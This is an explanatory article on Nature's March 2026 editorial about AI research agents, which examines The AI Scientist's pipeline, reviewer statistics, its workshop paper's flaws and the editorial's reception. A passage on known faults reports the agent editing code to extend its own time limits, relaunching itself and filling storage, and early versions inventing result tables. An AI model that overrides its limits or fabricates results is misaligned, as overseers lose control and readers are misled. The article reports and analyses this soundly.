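# Nature's March 2026 editorial on governing AI-conducted research

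## What is the editorial, and what led to it?

On 25 March 2026 the scientific journal Nature published an editorial, "AI scientists are changing research — institutions, funders and publishers must respond". It was prompted by a research paper, published online in Nature the same day, in which eight researchers describe The AI Scientist, a computer system that takes a machine-learning study from the first idea to a finished manuscript. Nature's editors called on universities, funding bodies and journals, which have built their rules around human researchers, to respond to such systems.

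The editorial's title and date come from Shimabukuro (2026), who edits the website ETC Journal and wrote about the editorial on the day it appeared. Shimabukuro worked with the AI assistant Copilot, so the post is adequate for a citation but a poor source for the details of an argument. This account of the editorial relies on pages that report on it, not on its own text.

A later Nature editorial on the same subject is easy to confuse with this one. According to 张 (2026), in *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*, a Chinese news report on AI companies that reach results before scientists do, the later editorial appeared on 16 September 2026 and urged AI companies to work with scientists on a reliable and transparent way of crediting discoveries. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its AI agent had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. When the March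 editorial appeared, the system in the news had got one paper past the reviewers of a conference workshop.

### What kind of document an editorial is

An editorial is an opinion article in which a publication's editors state the publication's position. *Other submitted material*, an archived Nature guide for authors, lists editorials among the sections that Nature's editors write and commission, and outsiders cannot submit them. Nature has traditionally printed them without a byline. *Editorials*, an older article in The Scientist, named Nature and The Lancet as journals that still ran unsigned editorials while other major journals were moving away from them. Readers who disagree with an editorial can write to Correspondence, Nature's letters section, which is separate from technical comments on research papers.

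A research paper presents methods and evidence and, unlike an editorial, goes through peer review, in which other researchers assess it before a journal or conference accepts it. Nature received the paper on The AI Scientist on 8 July 2025 and accepted it on 11 February 2026.

An editorial also differs from a news report because its purpose is to recommend something, though it may recount the same facts. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* and *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026), written for the German broadcaster DW, are news reports on the same events. Both tell the story of the system and quote outside experts on it.

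The editorial's recommendation is not binding. By contrast, papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning meeting, must meet its rules on AI use. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and that authors who use AI must state how they used it. Sui admitted, however, that organisers usually lack the tools to detect AI-written text reliably. Nature's publisher, Springer Nature, is one of the "publishers" in the editorial's title, but the editorial does not itself change the company's requirements for authors.

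### Models, agents and the word "scientist"

The AI Scientist comes from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and its partners at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Canada and the University of Oxford. It runs on large language models (LLMs), AI models that developers train on text and that write prose and code. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, give the standard description of how they work. The model learns the conditional probability

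$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta),$$

where $x_t$ is the next token (a unit of text similar to a word), $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the numbers that training has adjusted. To produce text, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

To do research, the model needs a surrounding program that prompts it for an idea, runs the code it writes, feeds back the results and error messages, and prompts it for the next step. An AI system that plans and carries out several steps of a study by itself in this way is called an AI research agent. When an agent has done most of the work, from idea to manuscript, the result is called AI-conducted research.

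"The AI Scientist" is the name of one such agent, but "AI scientists" in the editorial's title refers to a whole class of systems. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, rejects the word "scientist" for these tools and argues that they cannot be authors, because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute.

### How computer science picks its papers

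Journal articles matter most in many sciences, but in computer science the top conferences are the main and most prestigious venues for peer-reviewed work, as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. Researchers submit a full manuscript, and several reviewers score it on points such as soundness, presentation and contribution. An area chair, who is a senior reviewer, then weighs their reports in a "meta-review" and makes a decision. Researchers often post the same manuscript publicly as a preprint before submitting it.

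Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings, usually on a single theme, with a lower bar for papers. In their preprint on the second version of The AI Scientist, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) put typical acceptance rates at 60–80% for workshops and 20–30% for the main programme of the leading machine-learning conferences. Workshop papers generally report preliminary or exploratory work.

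The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" at ICLR 2025, collected negative results from ideas that had been expected to work. It accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32% that year. Sachs reported that Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning, told the Science Media Center Germany that not all scientists regard a study accepted there as a true peer-reviewed article.

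Even at the main conferences, reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, another top machine-learning conference, had separate groups of reviewers judge the same submissions. According to figures reproduced by Lu and colleagues, the second group rejected 52% of the papers the first had accepted and accepted 17% of those the first had rejected. If the first group's decisions are treated as correct, the second group was right about 48% of the good papers and 83% of the bad ones. The average of the two, called "balanced accuracy", is about 66%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers used this human score as the standard for their Automated Reviewer, the part of The AI Scientist that scores papers and recommends acceptance or rejection. Matching it is a real result, although 66% is a fairly low target.

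### From preprint to Nature

The first version appeared as a preprint in August 2024. Lu and colleagues presented it as the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery and put the cost at less than $15 per paper. The system started from code that people had written for it and worked in three areas of machine learning. The team judged the resulting papers mainly with an LLM-based reviewer it had built, and had not yet submitted any to a human programme committee.

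That came with the second version, which Yamada and colleagues described in April 2025. It no longer needed the human-written starting code. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three AI-written manuscripts to the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop, which received 43 submissions. One manuscript's average score was 6.33 out of 10, high enough to pass the workshop's threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

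Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student would also get one of three submissions accepted at a venue with a 70% acceptance rate. If each submission independently has a 70% chance, at least one of the three gets in about 97% of the time. The result was new in that no person had written the text or the code.

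Other groups were making similar claims. According to Scientific American, the Autoscience Institute said that ICLR workshops had accepted papers by its AI system before The AI Scientist's paper was accepted. The company Intology reported that its system, Zochi, had passed peer review for the main proceedings of a large computational linguistics conference, though people had checked the results and dealt with the reviewers. The editorial was therefore a response to a trend of which The AI Scientist was the best-documented case.

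The team submitted its paper to Nature in July 2025. Sakana AI says the paper consolidates the two earlier stages and adds new results, chiefly that the Automated Reviewer gives higher scores to papers produced by newer models. Nature accepted it on 11 February 2026, published it online on 25 March, and printed it in the 26 March issue (volume 651, pages 914–919).

When newspapers and magazines announced in March 2026 that an AI-written paper had passed peer review, the preprint reporting it was almost a year old, because the work had taken so long to get into print. The newest models that Lu and colleagues list for the most autonomous version, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, date from the first half of 2025. An older one, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was already in use for the preprint of August 2024. The age of these models matters when reading the editorial as a response to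 the AI of spring 2026.

### Nature did not publish a paper by an AI

Nature published a paper by eight human authors about The AI Scientist. The system itself wrote a different and much shorter paper on a narrow technical question. Because both papers "passed peer review", some press accounts have merged them, wrongly reporting that the conference accepted the system's paper and Nature then published it.

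| | The paper in Nature | The AI-written workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* | *Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization* |
| Who wrote it | Eight researchers | The AI Scientist; people picked it from a larger batch of outputs |
| Subject | The AI Scientist and how well it performs | Whether an extra penalty during training helps neural networks to combine familiar parts in new ways (it did not) |
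| Who reviewed it | Nature's referees | Three reviewers for a workshop at ICLR 2025 |
| Outcome | Published on 25 March 2026 | Scored above the threshold; withdrawn before publication |

The confusion is partly understandable, because Lu and colleagues reproduced selected pages of the AI-written paper as a figure in their Nature study and put the whole paper in the supplementary material. They included it as an example of the system's output, much as a paper on a new microscope includes pictures taken with it. UBC Computer Science's announcement, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, simplified matters further. It correctly credits the Nature study to people, but mentions only one AI-written submission to the workshop and leaves out the two that failed.

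Calling the AI-written paper "accepted" is also imprecise, because the workshop never finished accepting it and never published it. The organisers told the team that it would "in all likelihood" have been accepted had it not been withdrawn. Lu and colleagues write more precisely in their abstract that it passed the first round of peer review.

The team had decided on withdrawal before the reviewers saw anything. Lu and colleagues explain that publication would have set a precedent for fully automated research when scientists had no clear standards for evaluating it or for disclosure, an author's statement of how AI was used in a study. A related gap concerns accountability, the duty of an identifiable person to answer for a study and correct its errors.

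A careful reader can spot some of those errors. LLMs produce hallucinations, false content that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist, and Lu and colleagues list inaccurate citations among the system's common faults. But p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting those that happen to reach statistical significance, leaves no trace in the manuscript. If a researcher or an agent runs 20 independent tests on data containing no real effect, with the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one comes out "significant" is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A paper that reports only that test may contain no false numbers, and its reviewers would need a record of the other 19 to see the problem.

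## What did The AI Scientist do, and how much did people do?

The AI Scientist saves the plan, code, results and any error messages from each experiment it attempts, including those it abandons, though reviewers normally judge only the finished paper. The long supplement to the Nature paper draws on such records and helps readers distinguish the software's work from its makers'. In the three studies submitted to the workshop, the software did the work from the idea to the formatted manuscript, and nobody edited the result. People chose the subject, decided which ideas to pursue and picked the three manuscripts from 37.

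### Finding an idea

A user first names a field within machine learning. The LLM then proposes research ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and a plan for experiments. The software gives it the earlier ideas to avoid repeats. To check that an idea is new, the system searches Semantic Scholar, an online database of research papers, and drops any idea that overlaps heavily with published work. In the 2024 version, the model can refine its search for up to ten rounds. It also rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

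Lu and colleagues list the ideas from one run of that version in the order the model produced them. The model gave 20 of its first 22 ideas a 9 for interestingness, and 21 of the 22 passed the check against the literature. Ratings this uniform hardly separate good ideas from bad ones. The researchers concede that the literature search can also miss earlier work, so the system can write a whole paper on an idea that someone has already explored.

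### Running the experiments

The 2024 version is "template-based", meaning that people supply a working program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The LLM plans up to five experiments, uses an open-source coding assistant called Aider to alter the program for each, and runs them one after another. When a run crashes, Aider receives the error message and can try up to four times to fix the code.

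The "template-free" version, which produced the workshop papers, writes its own starting program and works through four stages:

1. **Preliminary investigation.** Get a simple version of the experiment to run.
2. **Hyperparameter tuning.** Adjust settings such as the learning rate until training is stable on at least two datasets.
3. **Research agenda.** Carry out the main experiments until the computing budget runs out.
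4. **Ablation studies.** Remove or change one component at a time to see what each contributes, again until the budget runs out.

Each stage is a tree search, which explores many variants of a program and spends most effort on the promising ones. For each attempt, the LLM writes a plan and code, and the computer runs the code. If the code crashes, the software marks the attempt as "buggy". If it runs, the software plots the results and has a vision-language model, an LLM that can also process images, check the plots. The software also marks an attempt as "buggy" if its plots are misleading or have unclear labels. It then builds on several attempts in parallel, repairing some buggy ones and refining working ones that an LLM rates highly based on their results, training curves and plots. At the end of a stage, an LLM picks the best attempt, and the next stage starts from there. For the workshop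 papers, Lu and colleagues allowed 21 attempts in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, 57 in all, each limited to one hour.

This procedure is somewhat like p-hacking. Picking the best-looking of many attempts is a normal way to tune a program, but the selected results tend to overstate how well the method works. The software repeats selected experiments with different random starting values and reports the mean and spread, which guards against a single lucky run but does not correct for having chosen among many designs. One prompt instructs the model that criticises each attempt to "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", on the grounds that later steps will deal with it.

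Once the experiments end, the LLM drafts the whole paper from a summary of the results. It then revises the draft several times, using feedback from a formatting checker and from a vision-language model that compares figures with captions. The system searches Semantic Scholar again for references, and the LLM writes a justification for each citation. The writing prompt for the workshop papers included advice on each section and described the workshop's interest in pitfalls and negative results.

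### Does the Automated Reviewer match human reviewers?

In the last step, the Automated Reviewer, which runs on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, reviews the manuscript. It writes five separate reviews from the manuscript's text under the NeurIPS guidelines, each with scores, strengths, weaknesses and a verdict. The same model, prompted to act as an area chair, then combines them into a meta-review and a final decision.

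Sakana AI claims that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". To test this, the team compared its decisions with ICLR's actual decisions on 1,000 papers from 2017–2024 and a further set from 2025. The 2025 papers are the fairer test, because their outcomes came too late to be in o4-mini's training data. The Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy on those papers was 0.66, the same as the human figure from the NeurIPS experiment, but it made the opposite kind of error from the human reviewers.

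| | Human reviewers (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| False-positive rate (share of rejected papers it would accept) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| False-negative rate (share of accepted papers it would reject) | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and bad papers, and it is about 0.66 for both the human reviewers and the Automated Reviewer. The humans were strict, accepting only 48% of the good papers but rejecting 83% of the bad ones. The Automated Reviewer was lenient, and its two rates were the reverse.

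Suppose a conference has to screen 1,000 papers, 300 of which deserve a place. At these error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 249 good papers and 364 bad ones, while human reviewers would accept 144 good and 119 bad. If AI research agents flooded the conference and only 50 of the 1,000 papers were good, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 42 good papers and 494 bad ones. It would be more useful for discarding weak papers before people read the rest than for choosing which to accept. In the first example, it would reject 387 papers, 51 of them good.

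Sakana AI also points out that the Automated Reviewer had a higher F1 score than human reviewers. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance with the share of deserving papers that were accepted. But a reviewer can get a high F1 score by being lenient. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the papers in the 2025 test, so a program that accepted every paper would have scored about 0.61, well above the human score of 0.49.

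The human figures also come from different papers, submitted to a different conference. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not exact" and explain that no better data exist. The test may also have been slightly too easy, because the accepted ICLR papers were final versions, revised after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions.

The model's leniency depends on its prompt. When the team added an instruction to reject in cases of doubt, the false-positive rate on a sample of older papers fell from 0.45 to 0.18, and the false-negative rate rose from 0.15 to 0.41. With that instruction, the model accepted about the same share of bad papers as the human reviewers (0.18 against 0.17) and rejected a smaller share of good ones (0.41 against 0.52). The team still kept the lenient prompt because the stricter one barely changed the balanced accuracy.

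### Do newer models write better papers?

The team used the Automated Reviewer to grade papers that The AI Scientist had written with a range of models, from GPT-4 (2023) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (mid-2025). Papers written with newer models tended to score higher, and the model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.517$). Lu and colleagues report that the average paper written with the most recent models came close to the borderline for a workshop. Sakana AI calls the trend a "scaling law", but it is much looser than what that term usually means in machine learning, which is a formula that predicts performance from the amount of data or computing power.

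The main weakness is that the system's own reviewer did the scoring. The Automated Reviewer works only from the text and does not run the code, look at the figures or search the literature. A newer model could therefore score higher by writing more smoothly, without any improvement in the science. When the researchers examined one AI-written paper closely, they found that spotting its real shortcomings took expert knowledge and that the Automated Reviewer had caught only some of them.

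The samples are also small. Each point on the trend represents three papers from the template-based version or six from the template-free one. A related result, that more experimental attempts lead to better papers, is based on 30 scores per point, but those scores come from only six papers, each reviewed five times. Better models probably help at least somewhat, but the size of the improvement will remain uncertain until independent people grade the papers.

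### The workshop test

Human reviewers assessed the papers for the workshop. Lu and colleagues had permission from ICLR's leaders and the workshop's organisers, and approval from the University of British Columbia's research ethics board because the reviewers were in effect taking part in an experiment. The organisers told the reviewers that a few of the 43 submissions were AI-written, but not which ones, and let them opt out of reviewing such papers. The team submitted only three papers to spare the reviewers extra work.

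Two of the papers fell below the acceptance threshold. The third, on "compositional regularization", received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions, comfortably within the 70% that the workshop accepted. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the organisers did not meta-review the paper because they knew it was due to be withdrawn, and in theory they could still have rejected it at that stage.

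The paper is about neural networks that read a sum such as "3+4" one symbol at a time and predict the answer. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert h_{t+1} - h_t \rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{main}}$ measures the error in the answers, $T$ is the number of symbols, $h_t$ is the network's internal state after symbol $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages large jumps in the internal state from one step to the next. The hypothesis was that this would help the network handle new combinations of familiar numbers and operators. Stronger penalties reduced the jumps but did not improve accuracy on the test. The original idea also included trials on two standard benchmarks and on machine translation, but none of these appear in the paper.

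According to the paper, the network had not seen the 200 test expressions during training. When the team checked the code, it found that about 57% of them were also in the training data, because the program had drawn both sets at random from the same source without checking for duplicates. This undermines the central measurement of a study about how networks handle unseen combinations, because the network could have answered more than half of the test from memory.

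The paper had other errors. Its formula applies the penalty to the network's internal state, but the code applied it to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol. The text concludes that an added "attention" mechanism made little difference, although the paper's figure shows that variant reaching 100% accuracy. The paper also credits the LSTM, the type of network it uses, to a 2016 textbook instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997.

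Two of the three reviewers let the team publish their reviews, and neither review mentions any of these problems. The reviewer who gave a 7 repeated the paper's mistaken claim that the penalty acts on the internal state. The other gave a 6 and reported a confidence of 2, which the review form defines as quite likely that the reviewer "did not understand central parts of the paper". Both liked the topic and the open reporting of a negative result. Their verdict is good evidence that The AI Scientist can write a paper that suits a workshop, but much weaker evidence that it can run a sound experiment.

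The team also reviewed the three papers itself, by the standards of the main ICLR conference. It judged that none met those standards but that one was good enough for a workshop. The Automated Reviewer rejected all three with its usual prompt. After the team adapted the prompt to a workshop's standards, the Automated Reviewer accepted the same paper as the human reviewers.

### What people chose

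UBC's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) states that the system can take an experiment from beginning to end "all without the assistance of humans". That is accurate within a single run, but it leaves out the choices that people made before, between and after the runs, which the supplement to the Nature paper counts.

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental runs | Write-ups | Result |
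|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 (shared pool) | 8 | 24 | Above the bar |
| Label noise | 25 (shared pool) | 6 | 7 | Below the bar |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the bar |

People filtered the output in three rounds. They first kept three of 161 ideas, choosing ones that suited the workshop and that current LLMs could realistically carry out. Next they discarded experiments whose code failed or did not test the hypothesis. Finally they checked the drafts for broken citations, missing or duplicated figures and excess length. Three of the eight authors list reading many AI-written papers and checking their code among their contributions. The team chose the paper that passed from 24 write-ups, far more than it had for either of the papers that failed. Three cases are too few to prove that the larger choice made the difference.

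For the pest-detection paper, people did more than filter. Real-world datasets often need preparation by hand, so the researchers picked several from Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets. They rewrote the prompt to steer the model towards fields such as agriculture and public health, and chose the one idea out of 136 that fitted their pest dataset. Sakana AI understated this work in 2025 when it wrote that the team "merely" supplied the broad topic and picked three papers.

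Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with many others. They are right about authorship, since no person supplied a sentence or a line of code. But a workshop has to deal with everything a system submits. If the team had submitted all 37 write-ups, the success rate would probably have been much lower than one in three, and the reviewers' workload would have nearly doubled. Yamada and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their 2025 preprint, saying they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one passing paper, not how often it would. They compared their own role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit.

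Deciding which work is worth pursuing is also part of research. In the supplement, Lu and colleagues say the system lacks "strategic scientific judgment", meaning the ability to tell a promising odd result from a bug. People supplied much of that judgment when they sorted the ideas and drafts.

The AI Scientist still needed less help than the two rival systems whose developers had claimed similar successes. According to the supplement, people wrote the related-work sections for Carl, the Autoscience Institute's system, and edited other parts of its papers. People steered the experiments and made the figures for Zochi, Intology's system.

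### Time, cost and known faults

A template-free paper takes from several hours to about 15 hours, the limit the team set. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at UBC and one of the paper's senior authors, told Scientific American that the estimated cost was about $140. The supplement gives a cost only for the template-based version, about $10–15 per paper. If $140 is the price of one run, the 30 experimental runs behind the three submissions cost about $4,200, excluding the time researchers spent on ideas, code and drafts. That total is a better estimate than $140 of the cost of one workshop-level paper, though it is still cheap by the standards of academic research.

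Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system's ideas are often similar from one run to the next and that it fails to carry out many of them. With the best-performing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the template-based version turned 37 of 51 ideas about diffusion models, a type of image-generating network, into finished papers, and 19 of 52 ideas about language modelling. They also acknowledge that the system's comparisons between methods are often unfair because it does not hold network size or computing time constant. In language-modelling experiments, its code sometimes gave the model being tested information about the words it was supposed to predict, which made the results look far better than they were.

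The write-ups also contain errors. One paper reported a "3.3% improvement" when its result had risen from 0.090 to 0.093 on a measure where lower is better. The same paper named the wrong type of computer chip, because the LLM had no way of knowing which type the team had used. Early versions of the system invented whole tables of results when data were missing. However, the main numbers in the paper with the false "improvement" matched the experimental logs exactly. The system also proposed an idea that a human team later developed, independently and more successfully, in a journal article that other researchers praised.

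The AI Scientist sometimes caused problems on the computer running it. In one run it wrote code that kept relaunching itself, and in another it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran over their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The researchers had run it with few restrictions, and now strongly recommend isolating it from the rest of the computer and limiting its internet access. They also advise readers to treat its papers as hints of ideas that a person might follow up, and not to take their content at face value.

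## What did the editorial ask for, and how was it received?

The description of the editorial below relies on published reports, not the editorial's own text. Two of those reports go into some detail. *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, an article on the general news site The Brighter Side, describes the editors' warnings. Shimabukuro's post in ETC Journal describes their requests, mostly while arguing that other people had already made them. The two accounts hardly overlap, so most points come from only one of them.

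Nature has published one sentence of its own about the editorial, in *Volume 651 Number 8107*, the contents page on its Japanese site. It describes the editorial as raising questions about how researchers should use AI and about the limits of that use. The editorial is on page 853 and the next one, on research in China, starts on page 854, so the editors had about a page to address three kinds of organisation.

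### The warnings

According to The Brighter Side, the editors accepted that AI systems can save time and money, but worried that they also produce convincing nonsense. The article's examples are fabricated citations and "statistically flimsy findings dressed up as discovery." The editors also warned that "one-click" science could tempt researchers under pressure, especially if fast output comes to count for more than careful work.

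Fabricated citations are the easiest of these problems to deal with, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. Weak findings are harder to catch, since p-hacking leaves no trace in the manuscript. Better software would not remove the temptation to use AI to publish more. If an AI research agent could write a sound paper for $140, a scientist whose next job depended on a long publication list would have more reason to use it. Universities and funders have far more say than journals in how much a long list is worth, which may be one reason the editors addressed them too.

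The Brighter Side mentions "Nature's editorial framing around the study" and then "the piece", but does not give the editorial's title. The piece is almost certainly the March editorial, the only item about The AI Scientist among the editorials, news stories and News & Views commentaries that Nature lists for that issue.

The Brighter Side's article also places other people's warnings next to the editors', so a quick reader could credit Nature with all of them. Lu and colleagues, not the editors, warned in their research paper that machine-written studies could strain peer review, inflate academic credentials, use ideas without credit and change the training of young scientists. The article ends with The Brighter Side's own suggestion that journals, funders, universities and conference organisers may need clearer rules on disclosure, authorship, evaluation and reproducibility.

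Shimabukuro reports further concerns: blurred authorship, accountability for errors, unequal access to powerful models, the loss of human agency in discovery, and rules that lag behind what the systems can do. Most of these are predictable from the editorial's title. Unequal access is less so, and The Brighter Side does not mention it. Copilot, which helped write Shimabukuro's post, could have added it, so it is not safe to quote as Nature's position without checking the original.

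### The requests

The editorial's requests, as reported, are broad, in the sense that an outsider could not easily check a year later whether anyone had met them.

**Institutions.** Shimabukuro writes that the editors wanted institutions to adapt their evaluation, governance, incentives and infrastructure to AI research agents. This identifies where a university should act but not what it should do, so a university could set up a working group and say that it had responded. It leaves open, for example, whether a hiring committee should count a paper that an agent produced in 15 hours, or who at the university should investigate when such a paper turns out to be wrong.

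The editorial's most detailed request is to funders. According to Shimabukuro, the editors asked them to rethink grant mechanisms, the criteria for evaluating research, and the infrastructure for science that relies heavily on AI. These are still topics rather than specific measures. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), a paper from October, is more specific. It proposes that funders ask every applicant for an "AI-use plan", modelled on the data management plans in which applicants explain how they will look after their data. It also proposes that funders accept time spent mentoring as a legitimate grant cost and pay for work that explains, replicates and teaches results found by AI. Anyone could check whether a funder had adopted the first proposal by reading its application form.

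The reports are vaguest about what the editorial asked of publishers. According to Shimabukuro, the editors called on publishers and institutions to respond before automation outpaces existing norms and rules, and the general remedy was stronger oversight and clearer responsibility. Neither report says that the editors asked publishers to make authors disclose their use of AI, though that would be an obvious request. Shimabukuro attributes that demand to an earlier editorial in The Lancet, which he says Nature's "closely" resembles, and The Brighter Side makes the suggestion itself.

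Some of this vagueness may come from the reports. Shimabukuro wanted to match each request to an earlier text, and a general paraphrase is easier to match than a precise one. But the editorial was probably only slightly more concrete than it appears in the post, because a single page addressed to universities, funders and publishers cannot have held a detailed programme for each.

### The objection that it had all been said before

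Shimabukuro's post is also the one direct criticism of the editorial. He argues that nearly every substantive concern in it had already appeared elsewhere, and that the editors had summarised a consensus that had been forming since at least 2023–24. He supports this with ten earlier works. The six that bear most closely on the editorial's concerns and requests are these:

| Earlier work | What it said, according to Shimabukuro | The matching point in the editorial |
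|---|---|---|
| NASA workshop report, March 2024 | Large AI models will transform science, but researchers must be able to verify and reproduce the results | Automation raises open questions about how to conduct and evaluate research |
| The Lancet, editorial, July 2024 | Hallucinated analyses and paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) could erode trust unless journals enforce disclosure and human oversight | AI makes existing problems of research integrity worse |
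| Bergstrom and Bak-Coleman, Nature careers column, June 2025 | Science loses something essential when researchers hand evaluation and writing to AI | Credit, responsibility for errors, human agency |
| Mangalam, *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, August 2025 | AI could reduce bias in the review of grant applications, or introduce new bias | Funders must rethink how they award grants |
| Xin, Kitchin and Kulik, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, September 2025 | AI agents can carry out large parts of a study, with risks to reliability and reproducibility | Institutions must adapt to systems that form hypotheses and run experiments |
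| European Commission report, 2025 | Researchers lack computing power, skills and clear incentives to adopt AI | Funders must adapt to automated discovery |

The other four are a report by the US National Academies, a survey of research agents published on the website Science in the Net, a blog essay from Harvard's Kempner Institute, and an essay on what happens when science runs at "machine speed" while peer review does not.

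The objection is strongest on research integrity and on the idea of an AI research agent. The Lancet's editors made their case in July 2024, a month before the first preprint on The AI Scientist, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* comes from Nature's own publisher. The objection is weaker on funding. Shimabukuro describes Mangalam's article as being about using AI to judge grant applications, which is a different question from whether and how to fund AI-conducted research. He says the European Commission's report treats slow adoption of AI as the problem to solve. Both use some of the same terms as the editors' request to funders, but neither seems to make the same request.

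The ten works also do not show that the discussion began as early as he says. Two are from 2024, eight are from 2025, and none is from 2023. They do show that it was well under way by the time the editorial appeared.

The post's summaries of these works need checking too, and several links in its reference list still carry the label "in Bing", after Microsoft's search engine. One summary can be compared with the original wording, because The Bullshit Machines, an online course about LLMs, quotes Bergstrom and Bak-Coleman. They write that a scientist who hands a task to an AI tool is tacitly admitting that the task is not worth a scientist's time, and that researchers who think they have saved time have given up a chance to think about science and to develop. The passage supports Shimabukuro's statement that they believed something essential was lost, but it does not mention credit or responsibility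 for errors, the points in the editorial that he says they anticipated.

Bergstrom and Bak-Coleman do anticipate a different point in the same passage, where they write that a scientist may start by handing over only the formatting of references, but that "under time pressure, the line inevitably creeps". This is close to the warning about "one-click" science that The Brighter Side reports. So Shimabukuro's general claim holds here, although he does not discuss that warning.

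Other evidence supports him. Two months before the editorial, Undark (2026) reported that the computer scientist Nihar Shah and his team had built an algorithm to flag faults they had found in AI research systems, such as choosing favourable datasets and reporting only positive results. A Nature reporter was already working on the subject in the summer of 2025. ISG (2025), the blog of a research group that had co-written a critical evaluation of The AI Scientist, describes an hour-long conversation with the reporter, who was preparing a feature on the opportunities and risks of AI-driven research.

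### Does it matter that the points were old?

Shimabukuro concedes that the editorial has value as a prominent summary and as a signal to mainstream scientific institutions. He ends by saying that in fast-moving fields the novelty often lies in who repeats an idea, where, and with what authority. He also presents the editorial as an example of how thoughtful human writers "rehash" ideas, sometimes usefully, though people more often criticize AI for this.

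The concession answers most of the objection, because an editorial does not have to be original to prompt action. A university president or a biologist is far more likely to read Nature than a NASA workshop report or a Harvard blog. If two years of similar warnings had not produced adequate rules, that was a reason to repeat them somewhere more prominent. The AI Scientist had also just received its most prestigious publication, in Nature, so the journal's editors had good reason to say what they thought should follow.

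A prominent journal can persuade a funder that it should do something about AI research agents, but the editorial's requests are too broad to establish what it should do. The funder has to look elsewhere for more specific proposals, which came from less prominent sources.

Any influence the editorial had is also hard to trace. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026), a paper that argues for developing AI scientists within reformed institutions, reports that by June 2026 funders and publishers were issuing guidance on AI in grant applications, peer review and publication. The European Commission and national governments were working on strategies for AI in science. But the Commission had published its report on the subject in 2025, so at least some of this activity started before the editorial.

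Apart from Shimabukuro's post, direct replies to the editorial are hard to find. *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, a letter to Nature by Schaffner and Torgler, argues that AI makes papers abundant while accountable judgement stays scarce, but it responds to a news explainer that Nature ran in July 2026. Pennock's September review discusses some of the same issues as the editorial, but places the main duties on the individual scientists who use AI research agents. Nature's editors returned to the subject in May with a new editorial, "Why AI cannot do good science without humans", which Nature Asia listed beside two papers on AI systems designed to work with researchers.

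### What researchers said about the paper

The research paper drew many more comments than the editorial. The best-known ones appeared in Scientific American and in Sachs's report for DW. Neither mentions the editorial, so these comments don't show what researchers thought of its requests. They also come from seven people, one of whom co-wrote the paper, rather than from a survey.

Scientific American called the paper's reception "lukewarm". Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, said the approach was "agentic and without any real novelty". Her criticism is of the method and does not cover the workshop test, which produced a new kind of evidence.

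Jeff Clune, one of the paper's senior authors, called the system's papers "okay but not great". He found some of the ideas truly creative but said that the logic, writing and thinking did not fit together well across a whole paper. The workshop paper supports his criticism, since its text contradicts one of its own figures.

Jodi Schneider, who compared The AI Scientist to a mediocre graduate student, also said that a student might take a whole semester to write a first accepted workshop paper, while the system needs no more than 15 hours. That figure is for one run, and the successful paper came out of eight. Eight consecutive runs would take up to five days, plus the time people spent sorting the results, which is still much faster than the student.

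In Germany, journalists got their comments from the Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert statements on science news. It published them on 25 March under a heading that accurately described the AI-generated study as accepted by a workshop. The statements included Jakob Macke's remark about workshops and peer review. Sachs quotes Iryna Gurevych, a professor of ubiquitous knowledge processing, as saying that the greatest risk is "placing too much trust in AI-generated results" and that the main defence is people's ability to think critically.

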